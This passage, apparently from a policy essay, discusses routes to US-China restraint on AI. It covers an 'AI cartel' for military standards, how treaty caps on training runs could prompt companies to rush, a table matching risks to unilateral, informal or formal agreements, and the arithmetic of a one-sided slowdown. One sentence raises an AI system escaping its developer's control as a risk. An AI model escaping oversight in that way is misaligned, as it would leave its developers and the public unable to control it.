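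Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. They point out that companies have joined restrictive groups before, to keep access to valuable markets or to get government help with the costs. The cartel's standards could make weapons easier to monitor, but they would not limit the size of a training run.

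A company that expects a cap also has reason to finish its largest run before the cap takes effect, particularly if the treaty lets existing models stay in use, as the MIRI draft does. If a run takes about five months, a year between signature and entry into force leaves time for two runs. The nuclear powers similarly hurried to finish tests before the 1958 test moratorium.

Negotiators could respond by freezing the largest runs as soon as the treaty is signed, or by applying the limit to every model trained after the talks began. The second method would remove most of the incentive to rush, but it needs reliable records from before inspections began. Each government could require its own companies to start keeping these records now, without waiting for the other.

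### Which route suits which risk?

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These pairings are design choices, not measurements of what governments want, but they illustrate that "AI risk" covers several problems. The table gives the route that seems most promising for each problem.

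| Risk | What would make restraint or cooperation possible | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse of a country's own models | Protection helps whatever the rival does | Unilateral measures |
| Poor safety testing | Both sides gain from better tests | Publishing methods, then informal standards |
| An accident that looks like an attack | Neither wants to retaliate by mistake | Informal agreement with written definitions |
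| AI in weapons | Each side can see some kinds of conduct | Tacit or informal limits on use |
| A race to build far more capable models | Both fear disaster and can detect cheating in time | Formal agreement with inspections |

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends a largely unilateral approach, in which the United States makes its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepares defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win or slow the AI race. These measures would be useful even if every negotiation failed, but they would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control.

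Safety testing is probably the easiest subject for cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has four years of experience with detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and that either country might make the next advance in safety. Both could publish much of what they learn without a treaty. More technical methods are harder to share. One study in Hatz's review found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required close contact and considerable trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

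Slowing the race itself is the hardest kind of restraint to achieve without a treaty. *America First* examines whether the United States, now the only country able to produce a frontier model, could slow down alone. It could for a while. A country nine months ahead that halved its pace would keep its lead for eighteen months if its rival continued at full speed. That might be long enough to improve safeguards, and neither country would need inspectors. But Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a rival that fears disaster less may use the time to catch up, and the leader would then face the same choice with a smaller margin.

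A longer slowdown would need the other side's agreement and a way to check compliance. Governments could begin by declaring their largest training runs, as Daley suggests, and add a cap only if the declarations proved accurate. The first declarations would also test whether each country knew where its own chips were.
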